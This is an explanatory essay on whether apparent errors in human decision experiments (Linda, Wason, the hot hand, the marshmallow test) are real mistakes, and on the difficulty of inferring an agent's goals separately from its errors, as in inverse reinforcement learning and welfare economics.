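*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) used a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, to test the conjunction rule that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman thought people break this rule because they judge how probable a statement about someone is by how well it fits that person. They asked 88 students to rank statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" below "feminist" but above "bank teller". Other people ranked the statements by probability, and their average rankings were almost the same (a correlation of .98).

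Resemblance doesn't have to obey the conjunction rule, so the students who ranked by resemblance made no mistake. The people who ranked by probability were wrong only if they understood "probable" in its mathematical sense and took "Linda is a bank teller" to leave open whether she is a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the problem to rule out other readings.

| Version | People | Broke the rule |
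|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reworded to include both feminists and non-feminists | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a possible $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate the original statements | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

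The reworded statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". People may have taken the phrase as a hint, even though it seems impossible to misread. Separate groups rated the statements, and the average was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the reworded version and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". The first two describe the same women, so merely mentioning feminism made the statement seem more probable.

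Doctors made the same error about patients. In one problem, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, in an average of 91% of answers, doctors ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Reading "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptoms could have explained this ranking, but 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had not read it that way. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the errors with another group of 24 doctors, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

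*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) focuses on the word "probable", which in everyday use can also mean plausible or supported by the evidence. It applies the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. Someone who takes "probable" mathematically can rank the two statements without reading about Linda, so a participant who assumes that the description matters will look for another meaning.

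To check this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Fifteen students broke the rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical explanation. Common explanations included "possibility" and "conceivability".

In a second experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group. This gave the description a purpose and made a second ranking by typicality uninformative, so students had reason to think that "probable" meant something else. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, it fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why this drop was larger.

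Another approach is to ask about frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. None of the 20 students who received this version broke the rule. But in earlier experiments with frequencies, errors fell from 73% to 23% in one by Klaus Fiedler and only from 85% to 81% in another by Jones, Jones and Frisch. Frequency versions also usually ask for numbers rather than rankings, which by itself seems to reduce errors by about 30 percentage points.

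Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar improvement and thought frequencies help people see that one group contains the other, which would make the usual answer a real mistake that a better format helps people avoid. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think frequencies help mainly by removing an ambiguity, and report that the term "frequency" matters more than cues such as the size of the group. If they are right, many people who gave the usual answer were answering a different question.

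The ambiguity of "probable" can't explain all of the errors, because the betting version doesn't use the word. Anyone who wants the $10 should bet on "bank teller", which wins whenever "feminist bank teller" does. But the bet was hypothetical. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found significantly fewer errors when participants had a mild incentive to answer correctly. Errors fell much further when participants could consult one another, especially in groups of three rather than two. Discussion can correct a mistake or clear up a misunderstanding, so this drop doesn't show which caused the original answers. The findings do suggest that the error matters less in economic life than the 1983 figures imply.

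The 85% figure therefore probably includes some people who misjudged a probability and others who weren't judging probability at all. The betting results and the doctors' dismay suggest that many made a real mistake.

### Which cards are worth turning over

Wason's selection task raises a similar question about what participants are trying to do. To test the rule that every card with an A also has a 3, most people turn over the A and the 3, or just the A, instead of the A and the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994) that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative about whether the rule holds in general.

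Suppose someone suspects that everyone who eats at a new oyster bar gets ill. It would be sensible for her to question people who ate there and people who are ill. A healthy person who ate there would refute her suspicion, but questioning the town's thousands of healthy residents would waste time, since hardly any of them have eaten there. Questioning the ill is like turning over the 3, and questioning the healthy is like turning over the 7.

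In Oaksford and Chater's model, the participant compares two hypotheses, that the rule is true and that the letters and numbers are unrelated. If she gives the rule probability *p*, her uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). She starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely, so her uncertainty is one bit, and it would be zero if she were certain. A card's value is how much she expects turning it over to reduce her uncertainty.

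For example, suppose that one card in ten has an A, and that one in ten of the cards without an A has a 3. If letters and numbers are unrelated, one in ten of the cards with an A has a 3 as well. The value of turning over the A is then:

1. If the rule is true, she will certainly find a 3. If it is false, she will find one with probability 0.1. She therefore expects a 3 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
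2. Finding a 3 would raise her confidence in the rule to 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty.
3. Finding any other number would refute the rule and leave no uncertainty.
4. On average, she would have 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits left, so turning over the A is worth 0.76 bits.

The same method gives the values of the other cards. In the right-hand column, half the cards have an A, and half of those without an A have a 3.

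| Card | Value if A and 3 are rare | Value if A and 3 are common |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

When A and 3 are rare, the cards rank in the same order as their popularity. In the experiments Oaksford and Chater reviewed, 89% of people chose the card corresponding to the A, 62% the 3, 25% the 7 and 16% the D. Oaksford and Chater argue that people assume rarity because the things everyday rules mention are usually rare.

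The model also predicts that people should switch to choosing the 7 when A and 3 are common. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 1999 by varying how common the cards were, and found at best a weak match with people's choices. The weak match is a serious problem for the model, because many explanations could account for a single order of popularity among the cards.

Another objection is that the instructions usually apply the rule only to the four cards on the table, so nothing on the back of the 3 can break the rule, and there is no larger population to learn about. Someone who turns over the 3 to learn about other cards has misread the experimenter's question, though she may be answering her own question well. Stanovich and West found that more able students tended to choose the A and the 7, which also counts against treating the popular answer as the more thoughtful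 one. Oaksford and Chater showed that the popular answer would be sensible for someone investigating a rule about rare things, but they didn't show that most participants were doing that.

### The hot hand

In research on the "hot hand" in basketball, the experimenters themselves made a calculation error. Many players and fans believe that someone who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no sign of this and called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

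Their main experiment involved 26 players from Cornell University, most of whom took 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers assumed that the two percentages would be equal on average if each shot were like a coin toss. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this assumption is wrong.

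Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and records the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. The eight possible sequences are equally likely.

| Sequence | Flips recorded | Heads recorded | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | none | undefined |
| TTH | 0 | none | undefined |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
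| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two sequences leave nothing to record. The average proportion for the other six is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. The coin is still fair, and four of the eight recorded flips in the table are heads. The average is below a half because every sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes, so the single tail recorded in HTT counts as much as the two heads recorded in HHH.

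A basketball player's record is like one of these sequences. If a player has a 50% chance of making each shot, her percentage in a record of 100 shots will tend to be below 50 after three hits and above 50 after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that the percentage after hits should be about 8 points lower than the percentage after misses. The Cornell players' percentage was slightly higher after hits, so they did much better after hits than would be expected by chance.

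When Miller and Sanjurjo adjusted for each player's accuracy and number of shots, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season was 12 points above the median one. Miller and Sanjurjo also compared each player's real record with shuffled versions of the same hits and misses, and again found significant streakiness. This comparison needs no correction because the shuffled records have the same bias.

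The correction removes the main evidence that belief in the hot hand is an illusion, but it doesn't establish how common the hot hand is. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) found that only one of the 26 players in the Cornell data, known as Shooter 109, had a record that consistently differed from chance once they allowed for having tested multiple players. He began with nine misses in a row, and later made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18.

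The other 25 may still have been streaky, because 100 shots are too few to rule it out. If a player makes 55% of her shots after a hit and 45% after a miss, Ritzwoller and Romano's formula implies that the best test they studied would detect her streakiness only about a quarter of the time from 100 shots. The test would need about 620 shots to detect it four times out of five.

Fans could still be wrong about how much a streak matters. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand where there is none, or respond too strongly to a real one. To find out, researchers would need to measure actual streakiness and people's expectations of it on the same scale, but Ritzwoller and Romano found no existing data that allow this.

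### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the psychologist Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for an adult to return with another. A child who doubts that the adult will bring it has less reason to wait, however much self-control she has, yet psychologists have often treated giving up early as a failure of self-control.

Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested whether such doubts matter in *Rational Snacking* (2013). They split 28 children aged three to five into two groups of 14. An experimenter first gave each child some worn crayons and promised to bring better art supplies if the child waited. She came back with the supplies for one group, but told the other group she was sorry, there weren't any. She then did the same with a small sticker and a promise of better ones. Finally, she offered each child a marshmallow and promised a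 second if the child waited for her to return, which would take 15 minutes.

| Experimenter | Average wait | Waited the full 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept her promises | 12 minutes 2 seconds | 9 of 14 |
| Broke her promises | 3 minutes 2 seconds | 1 of 14 |

The difference could be a reasonable response to the evidence. Suppose a child starts out thinking the experimenter is equally likely to have any rate of keeping promises. She should put the chance that the next one will be kept at three in four after two kept promises, and at one in four after two broken ones. She keeps the first marshmallow even if the second never comes, so waiting gains her three-quarters of a marshmallow on average in the first case and a quarter in the second. If waiting bothers her as much as losing half a marshmallow would, she should wait only for the reliable experimenter.

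A child who waits and then gives up may not have lost her self-control. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argued in 2013 that when people don't know how long a delay will last, the time they have already waited can be evidence that the remaining wait will be long. Suppose a child thinks there is a 60% chance that the adult will return with the second marshmallow in two minutes, and otherwise won't bring one at all. If each minute of waiting is as bad for her as losing a tenth of a marshmallow, planning to wait two minutes is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 = 1.4, compared with 1 for eating immediately. If nobody has come after two minutes, she should eat the marshmallow. An observer might think her willpower ran out, although she followed the best plan from the start.

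Kidd and colleagues' groups were small, though the difference between them was large. It is less clear why the broken promises mattered. They may have made the children sad, or less willing to cooperate with someone who had let them down, without changing what the children expected. Five of the 14 children with the reliable experimenter still didn't wait the full 15 minutes, so self-control may well have mattered too. Children in the usual version of the test haven't just seen the experimenter break two promises, so researchers would need separate evidence about whom those children trust to explain differences in their waiting by trust.

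### When the agent's own model is coarse

If the children waited less because they trusted the experimenter less, an evaluator who treats all promises alike has a coarse model of the children. When an evaluator ignores distinctions that the agent makes, the agent's behaviour seems to vary for no reason. An agent can also have a coarse model of the world. If her model merges things whose differences matter to her goals, she fails to adjust her choices to those differences.

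Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a probability in response to evidence, and the result is called the posterior. *Coarse Bayesianism* (Jakobsen, 2019) describes an agent who divides all possible posteriors into cells and picks one belief to represent each cell. When she receives evidence, she finds the cell that contains the correct posterior and adopts the belief that represents that cell.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a used car has a serious fault. She sorts probabilities into three cells, using 0.1 for anything below 0.3, 0.5 for anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.9 for anything above 0.7.

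| Evidence | Correct posterior | Belief she adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A noise that is twice as likely if the car is faulty | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A leak that is three times as likely if the car is faulty | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Two independent noises like the first, considered together | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| The same two noises, considered one at a time | 0.80 | 0.5 |

She ignores the noise and overreacts to the leak. In the last row, she returns to 0.5 after the first noise, so the second noise also takes her only to 0.67 and back. She will never become more suspicious of the car, however many such noises she hears one at a time.

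These errors can cost her money. Suppose a friend sells tickets that pay a dollar if the car is faulty. After hearing the noise, she would turn down a ticket for 60 cents, although it is worth 67. After seeing the leak, she would pay 85 cents for a ticket worth 75. If she had never inspected the car, she would have kept her belief of 0.5 and refused to pay 85 cents, so the inspection can leave her worse off. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) proves that more informative evidence doesn't always benefit such an agent, whereas someone who follows Bayes' rule can always expect to do at least as well with more informative evidence as without it.

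An evaluator who learned the buyer's cells could predict all of these beliefs, but the beliefs would still depart from Bayes' rule and the buyer would still overpay for the ticket. The coffee drinker's choices, by contrast, became consistent once the evaluator distinguished morning coffee from night coffee. As with the buyer, a finer model of an AI system would explain its errors without removing them if the system's own model of the world leaves out a distinction that its task depends on.

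An evaluator might worry that some set of cells could explain any mistake. Jakobsen shows that this isn't so, because an agent's beliefs fit his model if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Only the relative likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis affects what she believes.
- If two pieces of evidence would each lead her to the same belief, she also adopts that belief when she learns only that one or the other occurred.
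- If the evidence exactly supports a belief that she is able to hold, she adopts it.

If her beliefs meet these conditions, they fit exactly one set of cells and representatives. No set of cells would fit if, for example, the buyer stayed at 0.5 when the correct posterior was 0.8 but moved to 0.9 when it was 0.75, because a cell that contains both 0.5 and 0.8 must also contain 0.75.

Coarse beliefs are a real limit, but they can be a good way to use a limited mind. In one of Jakobsen's interpretations, the agent can't work out the exact posterior and uses the cells as an approximation. His 2019 summary had the agent compute the posterior and then replace it, which would save her no effort. In the 2025 version, she only has to find the cell it falls in, for example by ruling out possibilities until one cell remains. Jakobsen also cites work by Andrea Wilson on an agent that can store only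 a fixed number of memory states. Its best strategy assigns a range of posteriors to each state, much as the buyer does. Such an agent violates Bayes' rule but may satisfy bounded optimality, since no other program that fits in its memory would do better.

Jakobsen points out that coarse cells can't explain the usual answer about Linda. Each cell's representative is a proper probability distribution, and no such distribution makes "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". People who bet on the feminist bank teller must be making some other mistake, perhaps judging probability by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed.

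## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from errors

The experimenters who promised children a second marshmallow could assume that the children wanted one, but an evaluator often has to infer both an agent's goals and its errors from the same behaviour. Engineers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine observes a person and infers a reward function. This function scores each action in each situation by how well it serves the person's goals. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the machine could learn without that assumption.

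### One policy, several explanations

In their model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation, so p(R) = π. All the person's biases are in the planner. The observer knows the whole policy, so he can predict everything the person will do, but he still has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

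A hypothetical dieter eats cake whenever it is in sight. When the cake is in the cupboard, she eats fruit, although she could easily fetch the cake. At least five explanations fit her behaviour, even with only two situations and two actions.

| Explanation | Rewards with cake in sight | Rewards with cake in the cupboard | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted fruit lover | cake 0, fruit 1 | cake 0, fruit 1 | Highest reward, but lowest when cake is in sight |
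| Satisfied eater | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 1 | Highest reward |
| Contrary eater | cake −1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit −1 | Lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | cake 0, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 0 | Cake if in sight, otherwise fruit, whatever the rewards |
| Absent-minded cake lover | cake 0, fruit −1 | cake 0, fruit −1 | Lowest reward, but highest when cake is in sight |

These explanations predict the same meals but call for different help from a friend. He should hide the cake from a tempted fruit lover and leave it out for an absent-minded cake lover. A satisfied eater needs no help, and a contrary eater would be better off if the friend always swapped her plate for the other one.

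Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Observing the dieter in more situations wouldn't help, since the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. A machine acting on her behalf has no safe option either. Tom Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

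### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them both, known as their Kolmogorov complexity, K. They prove that the satisfied eater, the contrary eater and the creature of habit are always among the simplest explanations:

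1. Take any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, and a program that outputs them.
2. Add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs the policy.
3. Add another short instruction that builds one of the three explanations from the policy. For the satisfied eater, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to any other, and supplies a planner that picks the highest reward.
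4. If the added instructions take up at most *c* bits, then K(satisfied eater) ≤ K(p, R) + *c*, and likewise for the other two.

Since this holds for every planner and reward function that fit, no explanation can be more than *c* bits simpler than these three. By a similar argument, reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards barely changes their complexity. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish the tempted fruit lover from the absent-minded cake lover.

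The proof assumes that the added instructions are short in the programming language used to measure complexity. This isn't true of every language, since someone could design one in which the symbol "0" stands for the explanation that the person prefers fruit but eats cake out of temptation, and every other explanation takes millions of bits. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones can express these instructions briefly, so the assumption seems mild. A small difference in length could still matter to an observer who halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, because ten bits would make one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. But differences that small depend on the choice of language, which is unrelated to the person's preferences.

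Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the others. A realistic account of a person would have to include the strength of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also depend on contested judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and can change when someone hears a new argument. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody can prove it without first defining the explanation that people would accept. Even if it is false, that explanation is at most *c* bits simpler than the others.

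Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If an observer limits only the complexity of the reward function, the agent can still be read as the creature of habit, who has no goals. A limit on only the planner's complexity still allows the satisfied eater, whose goals include every detail of what she does. An observer who redescribes outcomes without limit, as in the defence of Herb's cyclic preferences among stocks, also ends up with the satisfied eater.

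*Goal-directedness*, an online essay, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. The theory that the wasp wanted to end up in the trap fits its behaviour better than the theory that it wanted sugar. A weak chess player who loses most of her games may likewise seem to be trying to lose. The essay's remedy is to include the agent's limits in the explanation, such as how many positions a chess player can examine before each move. This helps if the observer has independent evidence about those limits. An observer who is free to assume any limits could also explain a strong player's wins as failed attempts to lose.

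### Choices and well-being in economics

Economists who judge policies by what people would choose have a related problem, which remains even if people never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death. Suppose that her well-being depends on what she could have had as well as on what she gets, and that her ranking, from best to worst, is:

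1. Death, when it is unavoidable
2. Cake, when she could have chosen death
3. Death, when she could have chosen cake

She picks the cake whenever she has a choice, although she would be happiest with no choice and a painful death. Asking her whether she wants the choice doesn't help, because the question gives her a way to avoid death.

This ranking defies common sense, but no observation of her choices can rule it out. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even if people are perfectly rational and the data are unlimited. The same difficulty arises in more ordinary cases. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity.

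Behavioural economists often treat people's departures from standard theories of choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach implicitly treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell. They consider this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic.

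The approach would treat the dieter as having a rational agent inside her that wants fruit, with the sight of cake interfering. But she may know everything relevant about cake and fruit, reason without error, and simply like cake more when she can see it. In that case, correct reasoning would not reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

One reply does not assume an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, corrected preferences can be a more coherent version of the ones she has, even if no part of her already holds them. This answers the psychological objection, but the dieter would be equally coherent whether she always preferred fruit or always preferred cake. An economist who wants to correct her needs some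 other reason to choose between the two.

### Which part of an agent is its preference?

Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that even knowing how an agent's mind works may not be enough to separate its goals from its errors. She imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then sees that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and she switches from eggplant to Xi'an noodles. Experiments have documented this kind of switch in many settings. It looks irrational because a dish she isn't going to order has reversed her ranking of the other two.

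Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed that such a diner has a fixed ranking but can consult it only through noisy samples. If she notices that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another dish, she has a clue that they are good. Aronowitz calls this the structural model and compares it with a dispositional model, adapted from work by Thomas Icard, which uses the same equations and predicts the same choices. In the dispositional model, the diner's preferences *are* her tendencies to draw certain samples, and she needn't have a stored ranking behind them. Similarly, balls dropped through a board of evenly spaced pegs pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the board represents the curve.

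| Is the diner rational in this respect? | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference between two dishes stays the same when the menu grows | Yes | No |
| She chooses as well as she can, given her limited access to her own preferences | Yes | No |
| Her choices always reflect her preferences | No | Yes |

Aronowitz doubts that researchers can use decision theory to choose between the models, since it describes what an ideal agent would do and not the agent's inner parts. Treating utilities as a guide to those parts takes the ideal model too literally. Brain data would help only if researchers already knew what makes something in a brain a preference. Simplicity favours a stored ranking as the explanation when someone's choices hardly ever vary, and a tendency to sample when they vary wildly, but most people are somewhere in between. Aronowitz concludes that researchers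 need new, partly normative criteria for identifying the preferences of an imperfect agent.

The same question arises for the agent that chose the worse bet 30% of the time because it drew only one sample. It may have accurate beliefs that it can't fully access, or its beliefs may just be its tendencies to sample. The difference doesn't matter for predicting its bets, but an evaluator who wants to call the agent rational has to say in what respect it is rational.

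Many economists avoid such questions by treating preferences as summaries of choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this view against philosophers, such as Hausman, who think a preference is a mental state, an overall judgement that one option is better than another. As with the colleague who drinks tea before big meetings, a consistent model needs outcomes as detailed as "coffee, on a morning with no important meeting, when enough is left for my flatmate". Someone who makes coffee while half asleep probably just likes coffee and has never formed an attitude to anything so specific.

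Such detailed preferences also wouldn't explain much. If a child swaps one trading card for another and says she preferred the new one, adults still want to know whether it completes a set or just looks nicer. Thoma therefore treats the detailed preferences in a model as a record of choices, from which an observer can infer the broader desires that explain them. This reading also lets economists apply the theory to rats and pigeons without assuming that animals weigh options as people do.

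Thoma seems right that a consistent model needn't describe anything in a person's head. But if a preference is a record of choices, the dieter can't choose against her preferences. Calling it a mistake to eat the cake must then mean that eating it conflicts with her broader desires, perhaps for good health. The five explanations of her meals show that different desires could fit the same record.

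### What a wrong model costs

This uncertainty might not matter much if a slightly wrong model of someone's errors led to only slightly wrong conclusions about her goals. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how wrong the conclusions become. It used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so nobody can check an inference about it.

Chan and colleagues started with an ideal simulated planner, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. They then changed one part of this calculation at a time. For example, a myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead, and an optimistic one exaggerates the chance of good results. An observing program used the planner's actions to update its probabilities for the possible reward functions. The tests used 20 small random environments with ten states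 each, a five-by-five grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to reach, and a simulated road on which a driver had to merge.

When the program had the right model of the person, irrationality often helped it learn. In the random environments, every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting that let the program learn more from 30 steps of behaviour than it learned from a rational person.

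Someone who always takes the better of two snacks shows which one she prefers but not by how much. If she sometimes takes the worse one by mistake, and does so less often when the difference between them is larger, an observer can infer the size of the difference from how often she errs. Under a standard formula for noisy choice, she takes the better snack 73% of the time if it is one unit better and 88% of the time if it is two units better.

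The driving results show the same effect. The program compared four possible reward functions, so it would give the true one a 25% probability if it learned nothing.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Log loss (lower is better) | Equivalent probability for the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever her goals were. The more short-sighted drivers did the same, except that those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake.

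The program did much worse when it had the wrong model. Engineers usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but make random slips. When Chan and colleagues applied this assumption to people with other kinds of irrationality, the assumption hurt the program's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In some cases the program would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

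Suppose someone on the grid looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. A noisily rational person would usually do this only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. The program therefore infers that she values them about equally, even if the distant one is worth four times as much to her. Seeing her take the same route again strengthens this mistaken inference.

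The model didn't have to be exact. The program often did better than with the default assumption when it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree. It also did better when it assumed that a myopic person discounted the future steeply, although she was actually planning only a few steps ahead.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Chan and colleagues specified the right kind of planner for the successful programs, which couldn't have inferred it from behaviour alone. Their evidence supports learning more about how people make mistakes, but it comes from simulations, mostly in very small environments, in which each person had a single irrationality, whereas real people have many at once.

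### What else an evaluator can use

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The charity that Davidson and Dennett recommend to interpreters is an assumption of this kind.

Kőszegi and Rabin show that even a modest assumption can go a long way. Suppose that a woman wants money equally however a coin lands. After seeing three heads in a row, she is offered two bets on the next flip:

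| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | $120 | $90 |
| Second | $85 | $120 |

She takes the second bet, although the first pays more on average. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she must think tails has more than a 54% chance. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image choice, and when she has seen no flips, she takes the bet with the higher total. This pattern suggests the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

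Knowing about this mistake helps us work out what she likes. After three heads, she prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She accepts one fewer piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples. An economist who insisted that she was rational could say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, but that theory is contrived to fit her bets and can't be used to infer her taste in fruit.

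*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), also by Kőszegi and Rabin, turns this into a general method. The evaluator assumes just enough about preferences to infer beliefs from bets, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, he looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, take a similar approach to choices that vary with seemingly arbitrary features of how the options are presented. The evaluator can narrow down people's preferences or, with stronger assumptions, identify them exactly.

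Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Hardly anyone's desire for money depends on how a coin lands, but it is harder to say whether a teenager who starts smoking is making a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. This suggests that people underestimate cravings they aren't feeling at the time, and someone who has never been addicted might underestimate them too.

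An evaluator can also ask people what they were trying to do. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose which axioms they wanted to follow and then revise any choices that broke them. But talking is also behaviour, so a complete policy includes everything the dieter would say, and some planner would make her say that she wants fruit when she wants cake. Her words are evidence about her goals only if the evaluator assumes that she usually knows what she wants and says so honestly.

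Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can help identify its goals when its actions fit more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he is ahead. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

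An observer could tell the two explanations apart by examining her decision procedure. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. However, the observer would have to know which quantity in her mind represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. It might be easier to watch her play a hand in which she has already seen Bob's cards. If she calls when Bob's hand is better, she probably wants him rather than the money, provided that she remembers which hands beat which.

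## Experiments that separate mistakes from unmodelled goals and limits

When a choice could be either a mistake or a sensible response to something missing from their model, experimenters change one feature of the situation, such as the reward for a correct answer, that should affect the choice under one explanation but not the other. Similarly, an observer who can't tell whether Alice wants Bob's money or his affection can watch a hand of cards in which the two goals call for different moves.

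### Repeating the choice

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Jim suspects from these choices that her preferences form a cycle.

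| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive on each day, and each choice that puzzled Jim matches two of the three rankings. His model of her was too coarse because it left out the day.

Evaluators often don't know what makes an agent's ranking change. They can still test whether changing rankings could account for the agent's choices:

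1. A cycle consists of three choices: A over B, B over C, and C over A.
2. A transitive ranking agrees with at most two of these, since agreeing with all three would make it a cycle.
3. If the agent has some transitive ranking whenever she chooses, then on average she agrees with at most two of the three, however often her ranking changes.
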